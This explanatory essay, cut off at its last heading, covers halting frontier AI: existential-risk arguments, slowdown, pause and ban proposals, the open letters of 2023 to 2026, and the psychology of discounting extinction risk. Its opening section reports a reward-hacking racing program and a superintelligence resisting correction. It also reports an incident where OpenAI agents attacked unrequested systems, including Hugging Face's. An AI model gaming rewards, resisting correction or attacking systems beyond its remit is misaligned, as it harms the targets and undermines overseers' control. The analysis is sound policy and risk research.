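# The political feasibility of halting advanced AI, and why people who accept the risk find a halt hard to imagine

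## What halting AI would mean, and where the question comes from

Proposals to halt artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies train on thousands of specialised chips. A halt is any temporary or permanent stop to the development of these systems. Its advocates want one mainly because of AI existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Several leaders of frontier AI companies publicly acknowledge that risk but reject a halt.

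### Why AI might escape control

A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process, which adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well. Developers do not write that behaviour line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can then adjust the weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt.

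A system can therefore learn an aim close to the intended one but different from it. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, describes a program that developers rewarded for points in a racing game. It learned to circle for points instead of racing to the finish. That is harmless in a game, but the worry is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in most or all cognitive fields. More resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and it might succeed.

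There may be little time to notice such a problem because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this has begun across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also pointed to an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

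Estimates of how likely the worst outcome is are only judgements, and they vary widely. In July 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI described a split between experts who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and experts who see 90% or more; Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is for anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which includes outcomes short of extinction. Because these estimates cover different outcomes and conditions, an average of them would mean little.

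Sceptics think the whole range is too high. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI depends on people for power, chips, mines and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each step in the long process of building one would give people a checkpoint at which to intervene. The Brookings commentary relied more on the state of the technology, arguing that progress had slowed and that no evidence suggested AI agents could do research even at a technician's level. METR's findings have since made that premise out of date. The argument that AI depends on people has held up better, because it does not require AI to be weak. But a checkpoint protects people only if they are able and willing to stop there, so this argument also depends on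 a halt being possible.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different measures in mind. These vary in what they stop, how long they last, and who enforces them. A slowdown, or pacing, lets development continue but limits its rate through rules or an agreement. A pause is a temporary stop that ends on a set date or once some condition holds, unless someone extends it. A ban, or prohibition, has no planned end and lasts until a new decision lifts it.

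Amodei's September 2026 plan is a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked for a pause in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included a much longer pause in its Plan A scenario, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses. Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement that amounts to a ban.

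| Proposal | Kind | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Slowdown | Nothing outright; companies limit the rate of capability gains | No fixed term | Companies with outside evaluators on site, then governments |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs; governments if the labs do not act quickly |
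| Plan A, in *Agreements Have a Clock* | Pause | Frontier development past the level of top human experts | 2035 to 2040 | The US and China, with inspectors who count chips and audit data centers |
| Scher and colleagues, 2026 | Ban | Large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence | Until development is safe, potentially decades | A coalition under US and Chinese leadership |

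None of these proposals would switch off the AI that people already use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) excluded products already on the market and most AI research from the pause. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would also permit inference (running a finished model), on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already built catastrophically dangerous systems, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, down to small clusters of chips. A late halt would therefore have to cover much more ordinary computing than an early one. Governments can also restrict deployment alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

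To stop training, a government needs a limit that inspectors can check. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward. The prohibition is strict enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when they wrote and that they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale danger begins. Chip factories could keep running, but the coalition would track their output, and anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

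Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a compute cap would not by itself pause progress, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states. The draft agreement therefore limits research as well, though research limits are harder to define and police than a FLOP threshold.

Slowdowns vary just as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists the AI Futures Project's options for pacing a company, with example figures. One option sets minimum shares of computing power, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Another requires a company to do its AI research with models nine months behind its best. A third caps existential risk at 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company at that cap all year would impose a risk of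 about 11%, roughly the level that alarms many experts. The project also lists a full pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power used to serve customers.

### The open letters of 2023 to 2026

The public demand for a halt dates from March 22, 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. If the labs would not, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. By May 5 it had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would like a pause and that a joint commitment would relieve them of competitive pressure. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk signed the letter, but his company xAI went on to compete at the frontier. He says the race would happen without him anyway. Amodei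 still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent scientists. The statement does not call for any particular action. Its organisers wanted to make it easier to voice the concern and to let experts see how many others shared it. AI safety featured at international conferences in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, a change that the Brookings commentary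 welcomed.

On October 22, 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, from Hinton and Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The signatories disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). By the definitions above it is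 a ban. Both conditions must be met before anyone lifts it, but meeting them would not end it automatically. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice, but conceded that the political will for it did not exist. A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, takes its name from the same demand.

The fourth text, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Mowshowitz, who admired the letter, stressed that it asks for preparation, not a change of speed now, and that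 its drafters avoided older words such as "pause" and "shutdown". He thought this care made so many signatures possible. Soares thought the letter played down the danger. The signatories ranged from an OpenAI employee who was "not in favor of stopping" to another, Micah Carroll, who thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

In August an opinion writer for Deseret News (2026) complained that none of the earlier appeals had made "the slightest difference". That is close to a fair judgment of the earlier letters. More happened in the months after the fourth letter, but nothing that amounted to a general halt. Amodei published his pacing plan in September. The same month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". In late November Anthropic delayed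 the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Each company acted alone and could resume when it chose.

### The puzzle

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which does not ask anyone to stop. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, later signed "Pacing the Frontier" as well. He has put the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10–25%, and he delayed his company's training run. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

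To people who favour a halt, this is a strange way to treat such odds. Soares observes that if engineers disagreed in the same way about a bridge, the authorities would close it. Scher and colleagues note that societies adopt strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. Richards and colleagues instead argue that researchers who really thought extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research, and since most do not, they must at some level regard the danger as remote. But a person can think a danger likely and still expect the proposed remedy to fail. "On the political feasibility of stopping AI" also discusses this pattern, which has two main explanations.

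One possible explanation is that people who accept the risk fail to face it. They agree that the danger is, say, 10%, but don't feel or act as though that were true, and they dismiss a halt before weighing it, perhaps because they assume everyone else would dismiss it too. The other is that they have considered a halt and soundly judged that it would fail, or that it would do harm by giving up medical and economic gains or by letting a less careful country take the lead. Even Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

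Both explanations could hold, for different people or for one person at different moments, but they lead to different expectations about what would change people's minds. If people are failing to face the danger, then a vivid accident, or the discovery that others share their fear, should make them willing to discuss a halt. People who have judged the matter soundly would need something else, such as a rival government willing to stop and a reliable way to check that it had.

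## Accepting a risk without treating it as real

David Scott Krueger, a computer scientist, wrote "On the political feasibility of stopping AI" for his newsletter, The Real AI. He is a former Cambridge professor who spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute and left it in early 2024. He considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. Many of the people he criticises put the odds much lower, but still high enough, in his view, that a halt should be easy for them to contemplate.

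Krueger thinks people often reason about AI as if the risk were not real, substantial and imminent, even when they believe it is. While they reason this way, they cannot imagine how the public would respond once it understood what is happening. He gives three examples.

One is the reaction to getting rid of advanced AI chips, which many people call too extreme. Krueger thinks the policy is clearly worth it if it avoids, say, a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years. A reader's comment on *Stop AI*, a post in favour of a halt, is an example of this reaction. The reader thought an international agreement to dismantle the supply chain for AI computing was "basically impossible", and feared that if it succeeded, the damage might end society's ability to progress technologically. But someone who did treat the risk as real could give the same reasons.

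Another example is when people say that stopping is too hard and propose milder regulation, such as mandatory safety tests. Krueger's *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* answers that the point of a test is to stop developers whose systems fail it. Anyone who supports testing must therefore be ready for a stop or confident that the systems will pass. But a preference for regulation is weak evidence that someone is avoiding the danger. *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, a largely sympathetic reply to Krueger, argues that treaties and regulation address different problems and rely on overlapping capacities. Someone might want regulation now because a treaty would later need the same inspectors.

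The last example is researchers who favour safer but much less competitive ways of building AI. They expect society to demand a substitute for the AI it goes without. Krueger thinks a frightened public might not demand one. If he is right, these researchers have misjudged other people, but they could still feel the danger keenly themselves.

### What the pattern is, and what resembles it

Krueger does not give a formal definition, but his examples suggest one. A person accepts the risk without treating it as real if she sincerely believes AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction soon, yet judges policies or predicts other people's reactions as if the chance were far smaller. She must also have no other belief about the benefits or drawbacks of a halt that would explain the difference. Without this condition, the definition would cover everyone who worries about AI and opposes a halt.

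Several other states of mind lead to the same outward behaviour.

| State of mind | View of the danger | Why the person does not back a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Negligible | There is nothing to prevent |
| Uncertainty | No settled estimate | She is waiting for evidence |
| Despair | Large | She thinks no remedy can work |
| Weakness of will | Large | She thinks a halt is right but does not act on it |
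| Considered acceptance | Large | She has compared a halt with the alternatives and prefers to run the risk |
| Krueger's pattern | Large | She dismisses a halt before comparing it with anything |

Uncertainty is a weaker excuse than it looks. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has already accounted for uncertainty, since they think AI probably won't kill everyone. Someone who can't choose between 1% and 20% still has to act on some figure in that range, and even 1% is alarming. Despair is easier to recognise, because a despairing person would gladly accept a workable halt if offered one. A weak-willed person has already reached the conclusion Krueger wants people to reach and fails only to act on it, like a smoker who agrees that she should quit but keeps smoking.

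### Belief and alief

Philosophers have studied simpler cases in which people's reactions conflict with what they think. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, describes the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it. Yet one woman clutched the glass side and a guard's arm, and did not dare move to the transparent centre. Gendler calls the state behind this reaction an alief. It combines a representation (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (get off), and a person's surroundings or thoughts can trigger it regardless of what the person believes.

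Gendler rules out the more familiar explanations. The woman is not deceiving herself or anyone else, because she would readily agree that the glass is safe. She does not doubt that the walkway is solid, and she has not forgotten it. An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin supports the same conclusion. His subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled the bottles themselves. They were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the bottle they had labeled "not sodium cyanide, not poison".

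People who accept the risk from AI have the opposite conflict. They believe they are in danger, but their alief is that they are safe. Gendler does not discuss AI, but her theory gives a reason to expect this. Aliefs depend on associations that people acquire from their own experience and inherit from their ancestors. Falls have killed people throughout history, but no one has experience of a superintelligence, and a chat window looks like ordinary office software.

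But alief can explain only part of Krueger's pattern. On the walkway it makes people hesitate, but they can still overrule it. Gendler imagines having to cross such a bridge to save her child, and thinks that she would shudder but cross. Judging a treaty is slower and more deliberate than stepping onto glass, so belief should have more influence there. A calm alief can easily explain why someone who puts the risk at 10% sleeps well, but it doesn't explain as well why she still rejects a halt after discussing it for an hour.

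H. H. Price's "half-belief", an older idea that Gendler discusses, fits that case better. Price considered people who avoid walking under ladders unless doing so would make them miss a train. Their evidence about ladders stays the same, but the belief disappears when it becomes inconvenient. Similarly, someone might say 10% in a conversation about forecasts and drop the figure when the conversation turns to industrial policy. Gendler thinks half-belief cannot explain the Skywalk, where the fear persists however high the stakes, but Krueger's examples are more like the ladder case.

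Philosophers also disagree about how much alief explains. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is real but thinks it explains fewer cases than Gendler claims. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues instead that people who act against their sincere judgements are in an "in-between" state that is neither quite belief nor quite its absence. If Gendler is right, people believe in the AI risk and something else interferes. If Schwitzgebel is right, many of those who say 10% do not fully believe it, and surveys overstate how many people accept the danger. Richards and colleagues suspected something similar of AI researchers.

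### When future alarm is a sign of present error

Joe Carlsmith, who has studied AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, found the same gap in himself. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls laughing and mentioning the film *I, Robot* when he first heard of the subject in 2013. He came to take the argument seriously but could not picture an AI catastrophe the way he pictured charred cities after a nuclear war. He thought only vaguely of nano-bots. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group, how to imagine AI killing them, the person suggested "whirling knives".

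Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as evidence that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because gut feelings are a poor guide to things people have not experienced. Recruits leaving for war may know that they will probably watch friends die, but not feel that it will happen. People know they are mortal, but a doctor's scan still shocks them. Carlsmith had also expected language models to improve fast, but the new ones still surprised him when he tried them, because his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew.

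Carlsmith connects this to a rule of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. His example is GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the frightening case does not feel very frightening from a distance, so she might use 20% for it instead of 50%, and arrive at 18% overall. When the model turns out to be scary smart, as she expected, she jumps to 50%. Most of that jump corrects her earlier mistake, since she had already thought such a model likely.

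The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. No one should see more than a 1-in-*x* chance that her estimate will later be *x* times as high. If someone's estimate is 1% today and she sees a 20% chance that it will rise to 10%, that possibility alone contributes two percentage points to the average of her possible future estimates, so 1% is already too low.

Carlsmith noticed this error in his own thinking. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he saw such systems, he would feel about 92% sure that humanity would survive them. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

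He grants that a person can sometimes predict which way her estimate will move without being in error. In his example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. She expects it to rise to 10% when a sign saying "no waterfall" fails to appear. That rise is small, and a jump to 50% would need new evidence. Future fear can also be mistaken. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that the danger will seem greater once she is on board, but she should not revise her estimate in advance. The same rule applies to pessimists. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

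Someone might call a halt unthinkable but be fairly sure that the next alarming system will make her want one. If she already expects everything she will learn from that system, she has reason to consider a halt today. But Carlsmith's argument is about probabilities and does not settle when to act. A person who agreed with Amodei that 2023 was too early for a pause could consistently reject a halt one year and expect to support it a few years later, as long as her reason was the timing and not that the danger would feel different by then.

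### What a 10% risk amounts to

Krueger's example of a 10% chance of extinction in ten years works out to about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same every year, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives a 90% chance of surviving all ten. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 10% chance that everyone dies means 820 million expected deaths. About 86 million of them fall in the first year, more than the roughly 63 million people who now die annually from all causes. These expected figures are averages over a 90% chance that AI kills nobody and a 10% chance that it kills everyone, leaving no later generations.

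Nuclear power gives a sense of the risks societies tolerate elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark for each reactor of one accident that damages the core per 10,000 years of operation, or a 0.01% chance a year. That is about a hundredth of the yearly risk of extinction in Krueger's example. A fleet of a hundred reactors that only just met the benchmark would have about a 1% chance a year of such an accident, which is roughly the same as Krueger's risk of extinction, but a core-damage accident need not kill anyone.

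One way to test whether someone treats the 10% risk as real is to ask about a different hazard with the same odds. If astronomers announced a 10% chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity within ten years, and dismantling the advanced chip industry would somehow prevent it, most people would probably want to dismantle it. Anyone who would do so to stop the asteroid cannot reject the same policy for AI merely because it is extreme. They need a different objection, such as that it would not work.

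The asteroid is an imperfect comparison because it offers no benefits and no company is building it. A closer comparison would be laboratories in several countries developing a microbe that has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years but may also lead to cures for many diseases. Someone who would shut these laboratories but leave AI companies alone has to name a relevant difference. AI may offer greater benefits, for example, or be harder to police. She might also say that the figure for AI is only a guess, but then her real estimate is probably not 10%. If the difference is large enough, she passes the test. The test can reveal a reaction she hasn't examined, but it can't show that a halt is wise.

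### Feeling the risk and still opposing a halt

Someone can be as frightened as Krueger wants and still oppose a halt, because the case for a halt depends on how much it would lower the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% with or without a halt, that 10% is no reason to support one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempted halt has a one-in-five chance of lasting, and that a lasting halt cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. If a failed attempt changes nothing, the overall risk falls to 9%, which saves 82 million lives in expectation. But if a failed attempt lets a less careful rival take the lead and raises the risk to 12%, the overall risk becomes 10.6%, which is worse than not trying.

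A halt would also delay whatever good advanced AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the risks of superintelligence, now stresses the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That condition is ordinary mortality, and superintelligent medicine might postpone death for a long time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He counts only the interests of people already alive, and finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. But in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he favours moving quickly to highly capable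 AI in many cases and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

A rough calculation shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. On current trends, about 680 million people will die over the next ten years, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If AI would have saved all of them, a ten-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 8.3 percentage points to save lives on balance, or about 0.83 points per year. Even a halt that cut Krueger's 10% in half would lower the risk by only 5 points.

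The result depends heavily on the assumption that, without a halt, AI would immediately start preventing every death worldwide. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the halt needs to lower the risk by 0.83 points over the whole decade. Halving a 10% risk would lower it by 5 points, about six times what is needed. The calculation also treats everyone alike, although accepting the risk is a much better bargain for an 85-year-old than for a 25-year-old American man, who has only about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45.

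*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Two decades earlier, Bostrom had included future generations and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it cut existential risk by a single percentage point. In a note at the start of an online version of the new paper, he warns that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. A commenter objected that ordinary people also want their children to live well and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour a later date, but concern for parents favours an earlier one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so being older has not made the gamble attractive to him.

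A halt would not eliminate all the benefits of AI. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, the guest argued that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if companies stopped training new ones. This is a good answer to fears about economic growth but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument depends on medicine that existing models may never produce.

### If the pause never ends

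In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, thought there was a 10–50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He feared that campaigns for a temporary pause would make this more likely. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, so if developers had to prove safety before resuming, governments might keep extending the pause for decades.

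Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel out the increase in around a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost of training further. In computer vision, according to one estimate, the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall about 10,000-fold in ten years. Once small groups could afford to train dangerous systems, governments would have to monitor them too. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

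One weakness of this argument is that governments would probably abandon a pause long before they accepted that much surveillance. That makes a permanent pause less of a danger, but it also makes a long one harder to achieve. Trends from a period of open research may also overstate progress under a halt that restricts research, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would. And a halt could include a way out, by permitting particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe.

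Barnett grants that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, even a police state would be the lesser evil. He opposed an indefinite pause largely because he did not find the arguments for catastrophe strong enough. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years cannot simply adopt his conclusion, because she rejects one of its main premises.

Ending even a short pause could be dangerous. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms during the pause, developers will have the means for a sudden leap in capability when it ends. Without the pause, they would have built intermediate systems and could have learned from each one's failures. Barnett expected governments to foresee the leap and hesitate to lift the pause, prolonging it. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

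How serious this is depends on what the halt covers. A pause only on large training runs would let chips and ideas accumulate. Krueger's proposal to get rid of the chips would leave far fewer to use when the halt ended, but at a much higher economic cost. Governments could also raise the limit on training computation in steps, so that developers still had to build the intermediate systems. That would reduce the leap only if governments kept enforcing the limit after first raising it.

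### Which explanation fits a given person

People can find reasons for dismissing an idea after they have dismissed it, so the reasons someone gives for rejecting a halt don't settle whether she judged it soundly or failed to face the danger. Asking what would change her mind reveals more. If she objects that rivals would continue, she should support a halt that includes them and that inspectors can verify. If she objects to losing the benefits, she should be able to say roughly how much extra risk she would accept to have them ten years sooner. If she still rejects a halt that meets all her conditions, Krueger's explanation becomes more likely.

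An opponent's reaction to an alarming incident is also informative if someone recorded her estimates beforehand. If she comes to support a halt but her estimates of the danger and of how well a halt would work have not changed, the incident probably just made the danger feel real. But an incident can also frighten rival governments and so make an agreement more likely to hold, which would be a good reason for a careful opponent to change her mind.

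Private behaviour is weaker evidence. People who put the risk at 10% still have a good reason to save for retirement, since by their own estimate they have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, though critics sometimes cite their saving as a sign that they don't treat the risk as real.

Supporters of a halt should answer similar questions. If a supporter cannot say how a halt would lower the risk, or what evidence would persuade her that a halt would raise it, she may be responding only to the size of the danger.

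## Why extinction from AI does not feel real

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% can still feel calm about it. Psychologists and sociologists have several explanations for this calm, most of which come from studying other dangers. Their research on how people grow numb to large numbers, on psychological distance, and on communities that keep quiet about a known danger applies to AI only by analogy. Experiments on AI itself have mainly tested whether vivid stories and warnings about extinction raise concern.

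### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with lists of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to recall.

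The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people dismiss the danger of extinction from AI partly because nobody can remember a human extinction, and by the time anyone saw one it would be too late to prevent it. Nuclear war is easier to picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) notes that when the film *The Day After* alarmed Americans in 1983, its viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

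The same researchers found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits the availability heuristic, but people may also have searched for regulation because it seemed a plausible remedy for that particular harm.

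Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found little sign that people put the odds of extinction too low, as we would expect if availability were the main problem. They asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely humanity was to go extinct, from any cause, within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, compared with 6% in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording, and these were not about AI alone. Still, the public already seems to believe that extinction is possible.

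Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most people therefore gave extinction a substantial chance, but not one they thought high enough to make preventing it the highest priority.

### Numbness to large numbers

One possible reason for such a high threshold is that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call this psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 paper, they reported asking people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, but 100,000 when it killed 290,000. In 2014 Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and others reported that sympathy can begin to fade with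 the second victim. People felt the most sympathy for a single child in need, and gave the most when there was only one.

Coleman and colleagues ran a similar test on extinction with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The median threshold was 9.5% among those who had thought about the city first and 20% among the rest, so the comparison with a city evidently helped people take in the scale of extinction. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education, those who had thought about the city first gave extinction no higher priority than the others did.

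In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants took a 10–15 minute course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. They gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5% instead of 12%. People may therefore give extinction low priority because of their moral views, not because numbing keeps them from grasping large numbers. Coleman and colleagues suggest that they might care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting humanity's future.

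In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those with one victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story about a hypothetical future event, so a danger can evidently be vivid without a real precedent. None of the stories was about extinction, though, and a story about one person's death may not convey that everyone else dies too.

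### How bad people think extinction would be

People may also overlook part of what extinction would destroy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the step from peace to near-extinction was worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. He thought the second step was worse, because humanity could recover from near-extinction, while extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

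Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The middle outcome was a catastrophe that killed 80% of the population. They randomly divided each sample into five groups, and gave one group the plain question and the other four altered versions. The table shows the share of each group who agreed with Parfit that the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was the worse one. It leaves out the minority who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order.

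| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, it has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder was that humanity could recover from the partial catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It roughly doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, which suggests that many had not been thinking about the future. The zebra version probably worked because people feel less for the animals that die, so the loss of the species stands out more. The sterility version may have worked similarly, although its effect in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

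Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first 80% was the worse step. Some of them may have considered the future and decided that it mattered less than the people who would die. Schubert and colleagues also recruited a small group of people who work to prevent extinction. Of the 28 who got the plain question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit. They may have chosen the work because they already held that view, or come to hold it through the work.

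Neglect of future generations cannot by itself explain why people stay calm about a 10% risk of extinction, because that is also a 10% risk that everyone now alive will die. This neglect matters more when people weigh a halt against the benefits of AI, as Bostrom's calculations showed.

### Distance

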